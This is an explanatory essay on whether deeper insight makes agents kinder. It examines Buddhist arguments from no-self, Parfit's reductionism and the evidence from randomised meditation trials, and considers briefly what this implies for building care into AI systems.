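# Does deeper insight make agents kinder, and what does the evidence imply for AI?

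## What would it mean for insight to make an agent kinder?

Many contemplative traditions, Buddhism most explicitly, hold that people who see reality clearly become compassionate. This insight is mostly about the self. A person comes to see that experience keeps changing, that nothing exists independently of everything else, and that there is no fixed self to defend. On this view, people are callous partly because they are mistaken about what they are. Psychologists have tested the idea for about two decades, mainly by teaching people to meditate and then measuring how they feel about and treat others.

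The same idea has since appeared in work on AI. In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) propose building Buddhist principles into AI systems. They note in a footnote that, according to Buddhist wisdom, an AI that understands interdependence "will naturally prioritize the well-being of all agents".

If that is right, developers could worry less about which goals a system starts with, because a system that understood enough would become benevolent anyway. If it is wrong, someone has to build in care deliberately, and a very perceptive machine could stay indifferent to everyone around it. The usual reason to expect this is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. For people, the stakes are more familiar. In *The limited prosocial effects of meditation*, Kreplin,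 Farias and Brazil (2018) mention hopes for meditation in prisons and in schools with high rates of conflict. They open with a saying, which websites attribute to the Dalai Lama, that teaching every eight-year-old to meditate would end violence within a generation.

### Four things people call wisdom

How plausible "wisdom makes agents kind" sounds depends heavily on what "wisdom" means, and people use the word for at least four things.

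Insight can mean knowledge, in the sense of having many true beliefs. A toxicologist's knowledge of poisons is as useful to a poisoner as to a hospital, so it would be surprising if knowledge in general made people kind.

Another is skill at reaching goals across many kinds of situation, whatever the goals happen to be. This is roughly what AI researchers mean by intelligence. Some accounts of wisdom sit close to it. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, describe wisdom as a set of strategies for problems too messy to calculate, with most of the weight on metacognition, which means monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. One of their examples of a wise person is Ron, a political consultant who imagines that his candidate has already lost and asks what might have caused it. That is a sensible technique, but a demagogue's consultant could use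 it just as well. (One of the processes on their list, recognising and integrating conflicting interests, does lean towards fairness.)

Contemplative insight is a change in how a person sees self and world, sought through meditation. *A Comparison of the Effects of Ethics- Versus Wisdom-Based Mindfulness Practices* (Furnell, Van Gordon and Elander, 2024) describes its traditional Buddhist content as insight into impermanence, unsatisfactoriness and no-self. No-self is the claim that no lasting, unified self exists over and above changing mental and physical events. The related claim of emptiness is that everything else, including things, goals and concepts, also lacks a fixed nature of its own. Insight differs from knowledge of these doctrines because the meditator seeks something "direct" and "experiential", as *Knowing the Knowing*, an article on non-dual meditation, puts it. A scholar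 can explain no-self accurately and still react to every slight as if it had injured a lasting, unified self.

Finally, "wisdom" can mean good judgement that already includes caring about others. Psychologists disagree about whether it should. Of the seven theories that Johnson and colleagues tabulate, four include concern for others in the definition. Balance theory, for instance, defines wisdom as using knowledge and skill to achieve the common good, and the three-dimensional model lists sympathy and compassion among its elements. The other three leave it out. The Berlin model is about expertise in difficult matters of life, the MORE model is about resources for coping with life's challenges, and the wise reasoning model is about humility, flexibility and taking other viewpoints. The common wisdom model, an attempt at consensus, has two components, which *A Common Model is Essential for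 a Cumulative Science of Wisdom* calls perspectival metacognition and moral aspirations.

If the definition of wisdom includes moral aspirations, "wise agents are kind" is true by definition, like "triangles have three sides". Researchers using this definition would not call a judge wise if she read people superbly, knew the limits of her own knowledge and weighed every viewpoint, but used all of this to ruin her rivals. Because no observation could count against the claim, nobody can use it to predict how a particular person or machine will behave. The definition may still be a good one, and it is arguably the closest to ordinary usage. But the interesting question is then whether more learning, skill or meditation will make an agent wise in that sense.

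Johnson and colleagues make a claim that could turn out false. They cite evidence that people with wise metacognition are more oriented toward the common good, and add, "Perhaps wise AI would have these qualities, too." Researchers can measure metacognition without asking whether someone cares about others, so the link is a real finding about people. *Navigating the unknown*, a more recent review, also connects wisdom-related processes with cooperation, but warns about the limits of broad self-report. How strongly such a link suggests that wise AI would share these qualities depends on why the link exists in people.

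### Three claims of different strength

"Insight makes agents kinder" could mean any of these:

1. Insight alone is enough for kindness (the sufficiency claim).
2. Insight helps an agent that already cares (the helper claim).
3. Insight and kindness merely go together (the companion claim).

The sufficiency claim is very strong. It implies that any agent that gains full insight becomes kind, whatever it wanted before, so a single agent with full insight and no concern for others would refute it. The footnote about an AI that "naturally" looks after everyone is a version of this claim.

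Under the helper claim, an agent must already have some concern for others, and insight removes obstacles to it, such as self-absorption, defensiveness or a rigid idea of who counts as "us". Steadier hands help a surgeon who wants to heal patients, but they don't produce that wish. The proposal by Laukkonen and colleagues looks more like this claim than their footnote does. It lists four principles for AI: mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality (dissolving strict boundaries between self and other) and boundless care. If the first three reliably produced care, it would hardly need to be listed separately. They may have had other reasons for listing it, but someone following their proposal would still be adding care as its own principle.

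The companion claim is that insight and kindness occur together, but insight doesn't cause kindness. Perhaps kind people are more likely to take up meditation, or the communities that teach insight also teach generosity. Insightful people would then be kinder on average, but giving someone more insight would not make them kinder. The correlation would be of almost no use for making a machine kinder, unless whatever produces both traits in people also operated in the machine.

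### What "kinder" could mean

Mascaro, Florian and colleagues (2020), in *Ways of Knowing Compassion*, divide compassion into awareness that someone is suffering, a benevolent emotional response, and motivation to help. Researchers can measure it by asking the person who feels it, the person who receives it, or an outside observer, and their answers may differ.

Prosocial behaviour is action that benefits others, though researchers use the term loosely. Pfattheicher, Nielsen and Thielmann (2021), in *Prosocial behavior and altruism*, checked 273 articles on these topics in four prominent psychology journals and found a definition in only 70. Definitions based on intention include privately praying for a sick friend. Definitions based on results exclude the prayer by itself but include flattering a boss who enjoys it. The most telling cases for whether insight changes anyone's priorities are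 those where the helper gives something up.

Four outcomes are worth keeping apart:

| Outcome | How researchers might measure it |
|---|---|
| Compassionate feeling | Asking people how they feel on seeing someone suffer |
| Self-reported kindness | Questionnaire items about being available to volunteer for those in need |
| Costly helping | Giving away part of a sum of money, or spending limited resources on another player in a game |
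| Doing less harm | Tests of aggression or prejudice |

People's reports of their own kindness and their generosity in practice often don't change together. The ReSource Project, a nine-month study of mental training with 332 adults, measured both, using questionnaires and tasks with real money. *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial behaviour* (Böckler, Tusche and colleagues, 2018) reports a correlation of r = −0.02 between trained participants' changes on the two measures. (r runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear association.) So the people who came to describe themselves as kinder were not, in general, the people who became more generous.

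Outside meditation research, self-reported altruism matches behaviour somewhat better. *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report* (Binder, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) used a questionnaire about concrete helping behaviour, which should give self-report a fair chance of matching what people do. Scores correlated at r = 0.27 with sharing in the Dictator Game, in which one player decides alone how much money to give another. The two measures therefore share about 7% of their variation (0.27 squared). The relationship is real but too weak for the questionnaire to replace observing behaviour.

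An agent can also feel more warmth toward others without doing less harm. When Kreplin and colleagues pooled randomised trials of meditation, they found increases in compassion and empathy but no reliable change in aggression or prejudice. The estimate for aggression was too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit, so this is weak evidence that meditation has no effect on it. Still, the distinction matters in principle. They mention a sniper who is fully mindful of body, feelings and intentions before pulling the trigger. For a powerful agent, human or artificial, doing less harm is arguably the most important outcome.

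### Three families of practice

Meditation practices have quite different aims, and only some are meant to produce insight. In *Reconstructing and deconstructing the self*, Dahl, Lutz and Davidson (2015) sort these practices into three families.

Attentional practices include breath meditation, in which a person focuses on the breath, notices when the mind has wandered, and brings it back. Mindfulness training, which teaches people to attend to present experience without judging it, largely belongs in this category.

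Constructive practices cultivate particular attitudes, such as care. In loving-kindness meditation, meditators deliberately call up goodwill towards themselves, then people they love, then strangers. If someone becomes more generous after months of this, that is little evidence about whether insight makes people kinder, because they have been practising goodwill directly.

Deconstructive practices examine the self and experience. The survey article *Prevalence, predictors and types of unpleasant and adverse effects of meditation* gives Vipassana as an example and describes the aim as dissolving the implicit belief that things, including oneself and others, exist independently. A meditator might watch the thought "I am angry" and look for the "I" that supposedly owns the anger. This family of practices bears most directly on the sufficiency claim.

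The boundaries are messy in practice. Böckler and colleagues note that many teachers of standard mindfulness courses instinctively add kindness to attention exercises. The ReSource Project separated its training into modules called Presence (attention), Affect (care) and Perspective (observing one's own thoughts and taking other viewpoints). Puhlmann and Engert (2025), in *How mindfulness-based training improves stress-related health*, place most of Perspective in the constructive family and only certain techniques in the deconstructive one, so it can't simply be read as the insight module. Even a study designed to separate the components of training may therefore not offer a clean test of insight.

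### How a trial measures the difference

Suppose 200 people sign up for a meditation study, and a coin flip decides whether each person meditates for eight weeks or goes on a waiting list. This is a randomised trial. People who choose to meditate may already be more generous, but chance spreads generosity, income and everything else roughly evenly across the two groups. A trial can therefore rule out the simplest versions of the companion claim.

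Afterwards everyone receives €50 and may donate any part of it. The waiting-list group gives €20 on average, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of €10. The meditators give €23, with the same spread. The effect size d is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation:

d = (23 − 20) / 10 = 0.3

Böckler and colleagues call an effect of 0.3 small to medium. If donations follow a bell curve, about 62% of the meditators give more than the average person on the waiting list, and a randomly chosen meditator gives more than a randomly chosen person on the waiting list about 58% of the time. Both figures would be 50% if there were no effect. An effect of this size can matter across a population, but it does not transform anyone's character. For comparison, Jacob, Cascant Ortolano and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of meditation‐only interventions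 on university students' resilience*, pooled trials with students and found an average effect of 0.27 on mental health outcomes such as stress and anxiety.

A waiting list is a passive control, because that group does nothing new. Another 100 people who take a time-management course would be an active control. If they give €22, the meditators' advantage over them is only €1, or d = 0.1. The other €2 comes from things that most courses provide, such as company, an encouraging teacher, the expectation of improving, and hints about which result the researchers want (demand characteristics).

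An active control can also isolate one part of a training program. Furnell and colleagues gave two groups of students the same first five weeks of training, on attention and ethics. For the last three weeks, one group focused on compassion, sympathetic joy and equanimity, while the other focused on impermanence, attachment and interdependence. A third group of students received no training. Comparing the two meditation groups addresses the question about insight much more directly than comparing either with the untrained students.

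Sample size limits what such designs can show. With 100 people per group, an observed d of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data) from about 0.02 to 0.58. With 30 per group, the interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.8, which includes both a modest harm and a large benefit. Furnell and colleagues studied 67 students in total across three groups.

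Larger studies would also face the problem that nearly everyone who volunteers for eight weeks of meditation already cares about somebody. If a purely deconstructive practice made such people more generous, the result would fit the sufficiency and helper claims equally well, because the concern was there from the start. To tell the two claims apart, researchers would need to study people who begin with very little concern for others and see whether insight alone gives them any.

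## Why would seeing through the self lead to compassion?

Anyone who claims that insight alone can create concern for others needs to explain how. The best-known explanation comes from Śāntideva, an Indian Buddhist monk whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates to the late seventh to mid-eighth century. His poem, the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, is a guide for bodhisattvas, people who commit to reaching awakening for the benefit of all sentient beings. In fourteen verses of the eighth chapter, he argues that because there is no self, we should be equally concerned about everyone's suffering.

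### The argument from ownerless suffering

A young man saves money so that he won't be poor when he is old. He feels no similar pressure to save for a stranger's old age, and if someone asked him why, he would probably say that the old man will be him. Śāntideva thinks this answer is a mistake. His argument, based on the translation by Priest, Garfield and Jenkins (2014), in *The Śāntideva Passage*, goes roughly like this:

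1. Suffering is bad, and everyone agrees that there is reason to remove at least some of it (verse 103).
2. Other people's suffering is as unwelcome to them as a person's own suffering is to her (verses 90 and 94–96).
3. So if she protects only herself, she needs to point to a relevant difference between her suffering and theirs (verses 95–96).
4. The obvious difference is that her suffering belongs to her (verse 92).
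5. But a person is only a series of events and a collection of parts, and there is no further thing that could own the suffering (verse 101).
6. So ownership gives her no reason to remove one instance of suffering rather than another (verse 102).
7. So a reason to remove any suffering is a reason to remove all of it (verses 102–103).
8. Since there is reason to remove some, there is reason to remove all.

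Step 5 is the doctrine of no-self. Śāntideva compares a person to a queue or an army. Prajñākaramati, an Indian commentator on the poem, gives the example of a line of ants, which may look like one continuous thread but is only ants.

Verses 97 and 98 support step 6 with the example of future pain. A toothache next year doesn't hurt anyone now, and the mental and physical events that will make up the sufferer don't exist yet. Someone who goes to the dentist today is therefore acting for a sufferer who is not strictly identical to her present self, so lack of identity is no reason not to act for a stranger too. Priest and colleagues reply that the cases differ. If she drinks too much tonight, the hangover will occur in her own series of events, not the stranger's. That causal link could justify looking after herself first, even if there is no self.

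The passage may also combine two different ideas. Priest and colleagues report that the verses on ownerless suffering seem to be later additions by an unknown editor. In the older version, the reader should protect others as a hand protects a foot, because they are all parts of one world. *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?* (Harris, 2011) attributes a similar reading of the whole poem to Wetlesen's *Did Śāntideva Destroy the Bodhisattva Path?* (2002). The older advice is to enlarge one's sense of self until it includes other people, while the editor's is to try to drop it. It isn't obvious that both would affect behavior in the same way.

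### Parfit's glass tunnel

The British philosopher Derek Parfit reached a similar view of persons mainly through thought experiments. His *Reasons and Persons* (1984) defends reductionism, the view that a person's continued existence consists only in physical and psychological continuity, such as the persistence of memories, intentions and character. On this view, there is no deep further fact about whether some future person is really the same person.

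In one of Parfit's cases, surgeons transplant each half of a person's brain into a different body. Both people who wake up remember her life and have her character. Asking which of them is really her is like asking which of two new political parties is really the old party that split. Someone could know everything that happened and still have no answer. He concludes that what matters in survival is psychological continuity and connectedness, not identity. Connectedness comes in degrees.

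Parfit writes that before he accepted this, his life seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and that when he changed his view, the walls disappeared. He became less concerned about the rest of his own life and more concerned about the lives of others. We would expect this change if the argument from no-self is right, but Parfit calls his account "simply a report of psychological effects" and adds that other people may react differently.

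Parfit's arguments establish less than this report might suggest. The Extreme Claim is that reductionism leaves people with no reason to be specially concerned about their own futures, while the Moderate Claim is that psychological continuity and connectedness still give them one. Parfit thinks that both claims are defensible and that he has found no argument to refute either. Even the Extreme Claim only removes a reason for self-concern. A smoker who accepts it might stop caring what his lungs will be like when he is seventy, but that wouldn't give him a reason to pay for a stranger's treatment.

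Parfit does connect reductionism about persons to morality. Suppose a donor can help only one of two people. She would do more good by helping the first, but the second has suffered more in the past. If she thinks persons are deeply separate, she may choose the second for the sake of fairness. A reductionist can more plausibly aim for the least suffering overall, just as most people wouldn't accept more suffering in the world to even out the histories of two nations. But the donor already wanted to relieve suffering. Reductionism changes where she directs that concern, and Parfit's argument doesn't explain how she came to have it.

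### Who is left to help?

Buddhist philosophers distinguish conventional, or everyday, truth, in which people exist and each has her own pains, from ultimate truth, in which there are no people beyond the events that make them up. Williams (1998), in *Altruism and Reality*, argues that Śāntideva's argument fails whether or not people exist conventionally. If they do, then "any difference at all between me and Archibald", as Harris quotes him, is enough for Williams to put himself first. If they don't, selfishness becomes impossible, but so does compassion. A nurse who can't distinguish the patient in agony from the visitor beside the bed doesn't know who needs the morphine. Williams concludes that Śāntideva has destroyed the bodhisattva path. He also thinks that pain without a subject is incoherent, because pain always hurts someone.

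Probably the strongest reply comes from the philosopher Mark Siderits. In *The Reality of Altruism*, Siderits (2000) agrees that the argument fails if Śāntideva denies that people exist conventionally, but sees no need for him to deny it. On this account, treating a series of events as one person is a convention that is useful because it reduces suffering. Children have to learn it. A small child who hears "You'll be sorry tomorrow" doesn't care what happens to tomorrow's child. Once she learns to identify with her future self, she looks after her teeth, and there is less pain in the world. But the purpose of the convention was to reduce pain wherever it occurs, so if she could prevent more of it by helping someone else, she has the same reason to do that.

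This shows how Śāntideva can recognise the difference between two people without letting it justify selfishness. However, Siderits concedes in *Reply to Paul Williams* (2000) that the argument fails if pains ultimately need subjects. He mentions that insight meditators insist that subjectless pains are possible, but how a pain seems to a meditator may not settle whether it has a subject. Siderits doubts that anyone can ultimately reduce persons to impersonal events, although he thinks reductionism can survive Williams's objections.

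The convention of treating people as lasting individuals may have uses besides reducing pain. Harris (2018), in *Altruism in the charnel ground*, discusses the philosopher Susan Wolf's objection to Parfit. Wolf argues that people can have lifelong friendships, raise children and pursue long projects only because they think of a whole life as belonging to one person. If so, a violinist has practical reasons to care especially about whoever will be giving her concerts in ten years, whether or not there is a deep self.

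Harris answers on Śāntideva's behalf by drawing on the first half of the chapter, where Śāntideva imagines visiting a charnel ground, a place where people leave corpses to rot, and argues that no ordinary relationship or achievement brings lasting satisfaction. If that's right, removing suffering may be the only good reason left for treating people as lasting individuals. But many readers will find the premise about satisfaction much harder to accept than no-self, since someone can stop believing in a soul and still think friendship is worth having.

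Śāntideva's own school creates another difficulty. He belongs to Madhyamaka, a tradition whose philosophers hold that everything is empty, pains included. Priest and colleagues, writing in *Moonpaths*, a volume by a group of scholars called the Cowherds, point out the problem. If owners don't matter because they exist only conventionally, then suffering doesn't matter either, for the same reason. Siderits suggests that the argument is provisional, and that Śāntideva offers it to readers who have not yet reached the chapter on emptiness. (The Cowherds disagree among themselves about how serious the problem is.)

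Priest and colleagues also describe a reading that doesn't depend on pains being more real than people, which they find in the fifteenth-century Tibetan commentator Gyaltsab. On this reading, suffering is bad whoever has it, and all sentient beings are alike in not wanting it, so anyone who puts herself first must explain what makes her special. But, as Priest and colleagues point out, anyone who accepts the first premise has already granted nearly all of the conclusion. The argument also makes little use of no-self. Someone who firmly believes in immortal souls could accept it, since other souls suffer too.

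### Caring about nobody

If the argument does remove every justification for favouring oneself, Śāntideva leaves his reader with two consistent options, to remove all suffering or to remove none. A person could care about strangers as much as she used to care about herself, or she could care about herself as little as she used to care about strangers, or not at all. Śāntideva rules out indifference on the grounds that everyone agrees suffering is worth preventing.

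Harris asks in his 2011 article what this agreement depends on. Most people believe they should relieve suffering if doing so isn't too demanding, and that it is fine to give their own welfare some priority. Śāntideva uses no-self to undermine the second belief while relying on the first. But both beliefs might depend on thinking of suffering as something that happens to lasting individuals. Harris imagines a world that contains only flashes of suffering, unconnected to any other experience, and has no intuition about whether anyone should remove them. Parfit quotes a similar worry from the philosopher Vinit Haksar, who asked why people should get so worked up about suffering if there are no persistent individuals.

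Śāntideva's defenders can answer part of this. A moment of deep depression, or of root canal treatment without anaesthetic, seems bad in itself, whatever anyone believes about selves. Harris is willing to grant that, but he denies that it obviously follows that anyone ought to prevent such moments. A Tibetan commentary on verse 103, published by the Tsadra Foundation, argues instead that although there is ultimately no self, conventionally everyone tries to avoid suffering, even materialists. This is true of nearly everyone, but it only describes what people already want. It would give no reason to prevent suffering to someone who had seen through the self and stopped wanting to avoid suffering.

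Apathy is therefore logically compatible with no-self, so no-self doesn't by itself entail altruism. But this doesn't show that people who gain the insight tend to become apathetic. Parfit, for example, became more concerned about others. He also expected ordinary self-concern to persist, because natural selection would have favoured it, and thought that arguments could only "stun" it for a while. So completely levelled-down people may be rare, even if the argument doesn't rule them out.

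### From belief to desire

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, inspired a more general objection. On the Humean view of motivation, a belief can lead someone to act only in combination with a desire. For example, learning that there is water in the next room will lead someone to go there only if she wants water. "Suffering has no owner" is also a belief about how things are, so if the Humean view is right, an agent who merely comes to believe it will have no more basic concern for others than she had before.

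Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" is a separate problem, and solving one doesn't solve the other. Motivational internalists hold that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. If they are correct, a person who concludes that she ought to help strangers will have some motivation to help them. But she would still need to get from no-self to that conclusion, and Harris's objections apply to that step. Other philosophers reject the Humean view and think that some beliefs can motivate people without any prior desire. They would still have to show that no-self is one of those beliefs.

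Insight could nevertheless change what people do by changing what their existing desires apply to. Suppose Maya wants suffering to end, and ignores strangers only because she thinks their pain is their own business. If she becomes convinced that pain has no owner, the desire she already had now covers strangers too. A Humean can accept this, and it fits the helper claim that insight helps an agent who already cares. But the result depends on what Maya wanted. If she only wanted *her own* pain to end, discovering that there is no deep "her" might leave her wanting nothing in particular.

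Siderits notes that pain naturally leads to behaviour aimed at stopping it, without any belief in being a person. So any creature that can suffer has a motive to stop the pain it feels, but this is narrower than a desire for less suffering in general. A child who pulls her hand away from a flame because it hurts doesn't need to want fewer burns in the world, and the absence of a self would not be enough to turn the first motive into the second.

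### Two kinds of self-grasping

Parfit believed his own conclusions on reflection, but he expected always to have doubts at some other level. He compared this to feeling afraid when he looked down from a window at the top of a skyscraper, although he knew he was safe. Tibetan philosophers distinguish two kinds of self-grasping in a way that fits his experience. Philosophical self-grasping is a belief, reached through faulty reasoning, in a permanent, independent self. Innate self-grasping is the sense of "I" that arises in people when, for example, someone insults them. A good argument might remove the first without changing the second.

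John Pettit, one of Williams's critics, takes this distinction from the Tibetan philosopher Tsongkhapa. As Harris reports, Pettit thinks Śāntideva's real target is innate self-grasping. He argues that if the feeling of a vulnerable self disappears, so will the selfishness that stems from it. This is a more plausible account of how people change than one based on an argument about ownership.

The Humean objection still has some force. Harris argues that removing innate self-grasping removes an obstacle to caring equally about everyone, but gives a person no reason or motive to do so. Without self-grasping, she might simply be calm. In his view, deeply realising no-self is necessary for completing the bodhisattva path but isn't a reason for starting it.

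Some Buddhist schools explain why insight would lead to compassion by holding that people are compassionate by nature and that self-grasping gets in the way. Removing self-grasping would then be enough to reveal their compassion, but this would apply only to beings with that nature. Harris doubts that Madhyamaka philosophers can use this explanation, because they deny that anything, including a person, has an essential nature.

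Śāntideva teaches compassion through deliberate practice, rather than relying on insight alone to produce it. He presents the motivation for the bodhisattva path near the start of the poem and leaves wisdom until the ninth of ten chapters. Between the two, he covers generosity, patience and other qualities for the reader to cultivate. After the verses on ownerless suffering, he describes exercises for identifying with other people's happiness and pain.

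In Śāntideva's wisdom chapter, an opponent asks whose task it is to relieve suffering if there are no sentient beings. Śāntideva admits that the effort rests on a kind of delusion, and says that the bodhisattva keeps it in order to relieve suffering. If the delusion strengthens her attachment to "I", he advises her to meditate on no-self.

In a 2011 article, Harris takes this as a clue that the verses on ownerless suffering may be a technique for someone who has already committed herself to helping everyone. When self-attachment arises she thinks about no-self, and when she becomes apathetic she thinks about people who are suffering. If insight reliably produced compassion, she would hardly need a remedy for apathy. Harris later agreed with Priest and colleagues that the verses can be both a meditation and a serious argument. Buddhist training traditionally combines study, analysis and meditation,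 so a practitioner could use an argument in her practice as well as accept it. Even so, a programme with so much direct practice in caring is easier to explain if its author did not expect insight alone to produce compassion.

### What each version predicts

The different versions of the link lead to different expectations about people:

| If this is right | Researchers should find |
|---|---|
| The argument persuades people and changes their behaviour | People who come to accept no-self favour themselves less and help strangers more |
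| Parfit's reaction is typical | People who become reductionists fear death less and care more about others, though self-concern may soon revive |
| Innate self-grasping is the main obstacle | Agreeing with the doctrine changes little, but people whose felt sense of self weakens become less defensive and more generous |
| People without self-concern level down | Concern for oneself falls, and concern for others stays the same or falls too |
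| Insight only helps existing care | Insight makes caring people more helpful, but does little for people who start with almost no concern for others |

Some evidence bears on the first two rows. In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) expected people who deny a lasting self to fear death less and be more generous, but found the opposite among Tibetan monastics.

A study that records only the difference between how hard people work for themselves and for a stranger can't distinguish compassion from levelling down. Suppose volunteers will press a button 100 times to earn a small sum for themselves, but only 60 times to earn the same sum for a stranger. After months of training in no-self, the difference disappears. If they now press 100 times for either person, they work as hard for a stranger as they did for themselves. If they press 60 times for either, they have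 become impartial but no more helpful.

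## Does meditation training make people kinder in randomised trials?

Most randomised trials compare how much meditators and a control group help others. On average, the meditators help more. Reviews that pool these trials estimate the difference at roughly 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. It is much less clear how much of this comes from the meditation itself, because most of the trials are small, many compared meditators with people on a waiting list, and in about half of them the researchers may have taught the classes themselves.

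### A seat for someone on crutches

In a 2013 experiment, the psychologist Paul Condon and three colleagues recruited people in the Boston area for an eight-week meditation course and randomly assigned them to start straight away or wait. Those who started straight away learned either mindfulness or compassion meditation from a Tibetan Buddhist lama on the research team.

Eight weeks later, each participant came to the laboratory, supposedly for tests of cognitive ability, and took the last free chair in a waiting area. After a minute, a woman arrived on crutches, wearing a large walking boot. She winced, sighed and leaned against the wall. The two women in the other chairs, who were working for the researchers, ignored her, which normally makes bystanders less likely to help. The researchers recorded whether the participant offered her the seat within two minutes.

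Ten of the 20 meditators did, compared with three of the 19 people on the waiting list. If the training made no difference, a gap this large would turn up by chance about 2% of the time. (Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if this figure, the p-value, is below 5%.)

*Model Behavior*, an article from the Mind & Life Institute, which supported the research, describes the meditators as five times more likely to give up the seat. Condon, in *Compassion and mindfulness based meditation nurturing pro social behavior and social networks*, correctly gives the figure as three times. Half of the meditators helped, compared with 16% of the people on the waiting list, a ratio of about 3.2. The larger number compares the odds of helping, which were 10 to 10 among the meditators and 3 to 16 on the waiting list, an odds ratio of 5.3.

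The result would also not have been statistically significant if two of the ten helpful meditators had stayed in their chairs. And 26 of the 67 recruits dropped out before the training ended. If inconsiderate people were more likely to drop out of the classes than the waiting list, the remaining meditators would have been more helpful than the people on the waiting list even if the classes had not made anyone kinder.

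The meditators had also spent eight weeks in classes with a lama, while the people on the waiting list had not. The researchers argued that if her example had made the difference, its effect should have been largest in the compassion classes, where she talked about relieving suffering. Six of the 11 people in those classes helped, compared with four of the nine who learned mindfulness. But with so few people, the true gap between the two classes could be more than 30 percentage points in either direction.

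*Mindfulness and Compassion* (Lim, Condon and DeSteno, 2015) was a follow-up that used an app instead of a lama to teach meditation. Students completed 14 short sessions over three weeks, either of mindfulness on Headspace or of brain-training games on Lumosity. The mindfulness sessions never mentioned compassion or loving-kindness. When the woman on crutches appeared, 10 of the 27 meditators (37%) gave up their seats, compared with 4 of the 29 people who had played the games (14%). The games probably hadn't made people less considerate, since 16% of the waiting-list group in the earlier study had given up their seats.

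This experiment is a better test, because both groups had something to do and neither had an inspiring teacher. But if one fewer meditator had helped, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Lim and colleagues also left out seven students who had skipped too many sessions, which could have made the groups less alike. The two experiments came from the same laboratory, so they don't show that other researchers would get the same result.

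The students also took a test of recognising emotions in faces and voices, and the two groups scored the same. Better emotion recognition therefore probably doesn't explain why the meditators helped more, and noticing someone on crutches takes little of that skill anyway. Lim and colleagues suggest that mindfulness may instead make people more attentive to their surroundings, or less biased towards themselves. Either explanation would fit the helper claim, that insight removes obstacles for people who already care. Neither experiment tested insight directly, although the later weeks of the lama's mindfulness course asked people to watch their thoughts without identifying with them.

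### Money for a stranger

Weng, Fox and colleagues (2013), in *Compassion Training Alters Altruism and Neural Responses to Suffering*, tested whether people would give up money, a bigger sacrifice than giving up a chair. For two weeks, one group followed a half-hour recording of compassion meditation each day. They pictured a loved one suffering and wished that person relief, then did the same for themselves, a stranger, and someone they found difficult. An active control group practised reappraisal, a technique from cognitive therapy in which people look for less upsetting ways to think about stressful events.

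Afterwards, each participant watched online as a player with $10 gave only $1 to another player, who had nothing. The participant had $5 and could keep it or spend any part of it, and each dollar spent made the first player give the second another $2. Spending $2, for example, would leave the other two players with $5 each. The compassion group spent $1.14 on average and the reappraisal group spent $0.62, a difference of d = 0.65. With 20 people in one group and 21 in the other, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from about 0.02 to 1.3.

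The researchers tried to hide what they were testing. They presented the game as a separate study, described it in purely economic terms, and left participants alone to decide. An experimenter also pretended to phone a colleague who was looking after the other players. There were no other players, and 15 of the 56 people who finished the study suspected this. Weng and colleagues left those 15 out of the analysis. The 15 gave about as much as the other participants, so leaving them out probably didn't create the result, but it removed over a quarter of an already small sample.

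A bigger weakness is that nobody played the game before the training, so the groups might have differed because reappraisal made people less generous, for instance by teaching them to feel calmer about other people's misfortunes. The compassion group also spent more than a separate sample of untrained people, which is evidence against this explanation, but that comparison was not randomised.

The game also mixed helping with punishment, because every dollar the victim received came from the unfair player. Weng, Fox and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Compassion in Altruistic Helping and Punishment Behavior*, therefore gave the people from the same training study two further games. In one they could pay to help the victim, and in the other to take money from the unfair player. The compassion group gave the victim more than the control group did, but spent about as much on punishment.

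This result is some evidence against the idea that meditators are more generous in such games because money matters less to them. The subtitle of *The impact of mindfulness meditation on social and moral behavior* raises that possibility, along with the possibility that they care more about others. People who had simply lost interest in money should have spent more in both games. But the sample was small enough to miss a moderate difference in punishment.

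Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer (2011), in *Short-Term Compassion Training Increases Prosocial Behavior in a Newly Developed Prosocial Game*, measured helping before and after training. Players in their game steer a character through a maze towards a treasure worth half a Swiss franc, and can help another player open gates along the way. Helping increased among 28 women who had a day of compassion training, but not among 32 women who learned a memory technique. Among the compassion trainees, those who practised longer changed more in how often they helped a player who could not return the favour.

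### Pooling the trials

A meta-analysis averages the results of many trials, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Four reviews give a fair picture of the evidence. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of the Effects of Meditation on Empathy* (Luberto, Shinday and colleagues, 2018) included trials with any population. *Does Mindfulness Training without Explicit Ethics-Based Instruction Promote Prosocial Behaviors?* (Berry, Hoerr and colleagues, 2020) kept only trials that observed behaviour and taught mindfulness without any ethics. *Effects of loving-kindness meditation on prosocial behavior* (Valor, Martínez-de-Ibarreta and colleagues, 2024) covered short loving-kindness exercises. The review by Kreplin and colleagues found 22 trials with 1,685 people and could pool 16 of them.

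| Review | Evidence | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Kreplin and colleagues | 16 pooled trials of various meditation practices with healthy adults | r = 0.26, equivalent to d ≈ 0.54 |
| Luberto and colleagues | 26 trials, 1,714 people, mostly compassion or loving-kindness meditation | 0.40 on self-reports, 0.45 on observed outcomes |
| Berry and colleagues | 29 effects, 3,100 people, observed behaviour only | g = 0.43 |
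| Valor and colleagues | 10 studies, 683 people, active controls only | d = 0.30 |

(g is d with a small correction for sample size. The equivalent for r uses the standard conversion, d = 2r/√(1 − r²).)

Kreplin and colleagues are the sceptics, and their paper's title describes the effects as limited, but they report the largest average effect in the table. The reviewers therefore disagree much more about what the average effect means than about its size.

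One reason to be cautious about the fairly large effect on compassion that Kreplin and colleagues found (r = 0.37) is that most of the trials measured self-compassion. In their list, six of the eight pooled trials with a compassion outcome used the Self-Compassion Scale, which asks how kindly people treat themselves. One of those six also measured compassion for others. The remaining two are the experiments with the woman on crutches. Self-compassion may be good for people, but it is different from the kindness to others that people hope insight will produce.

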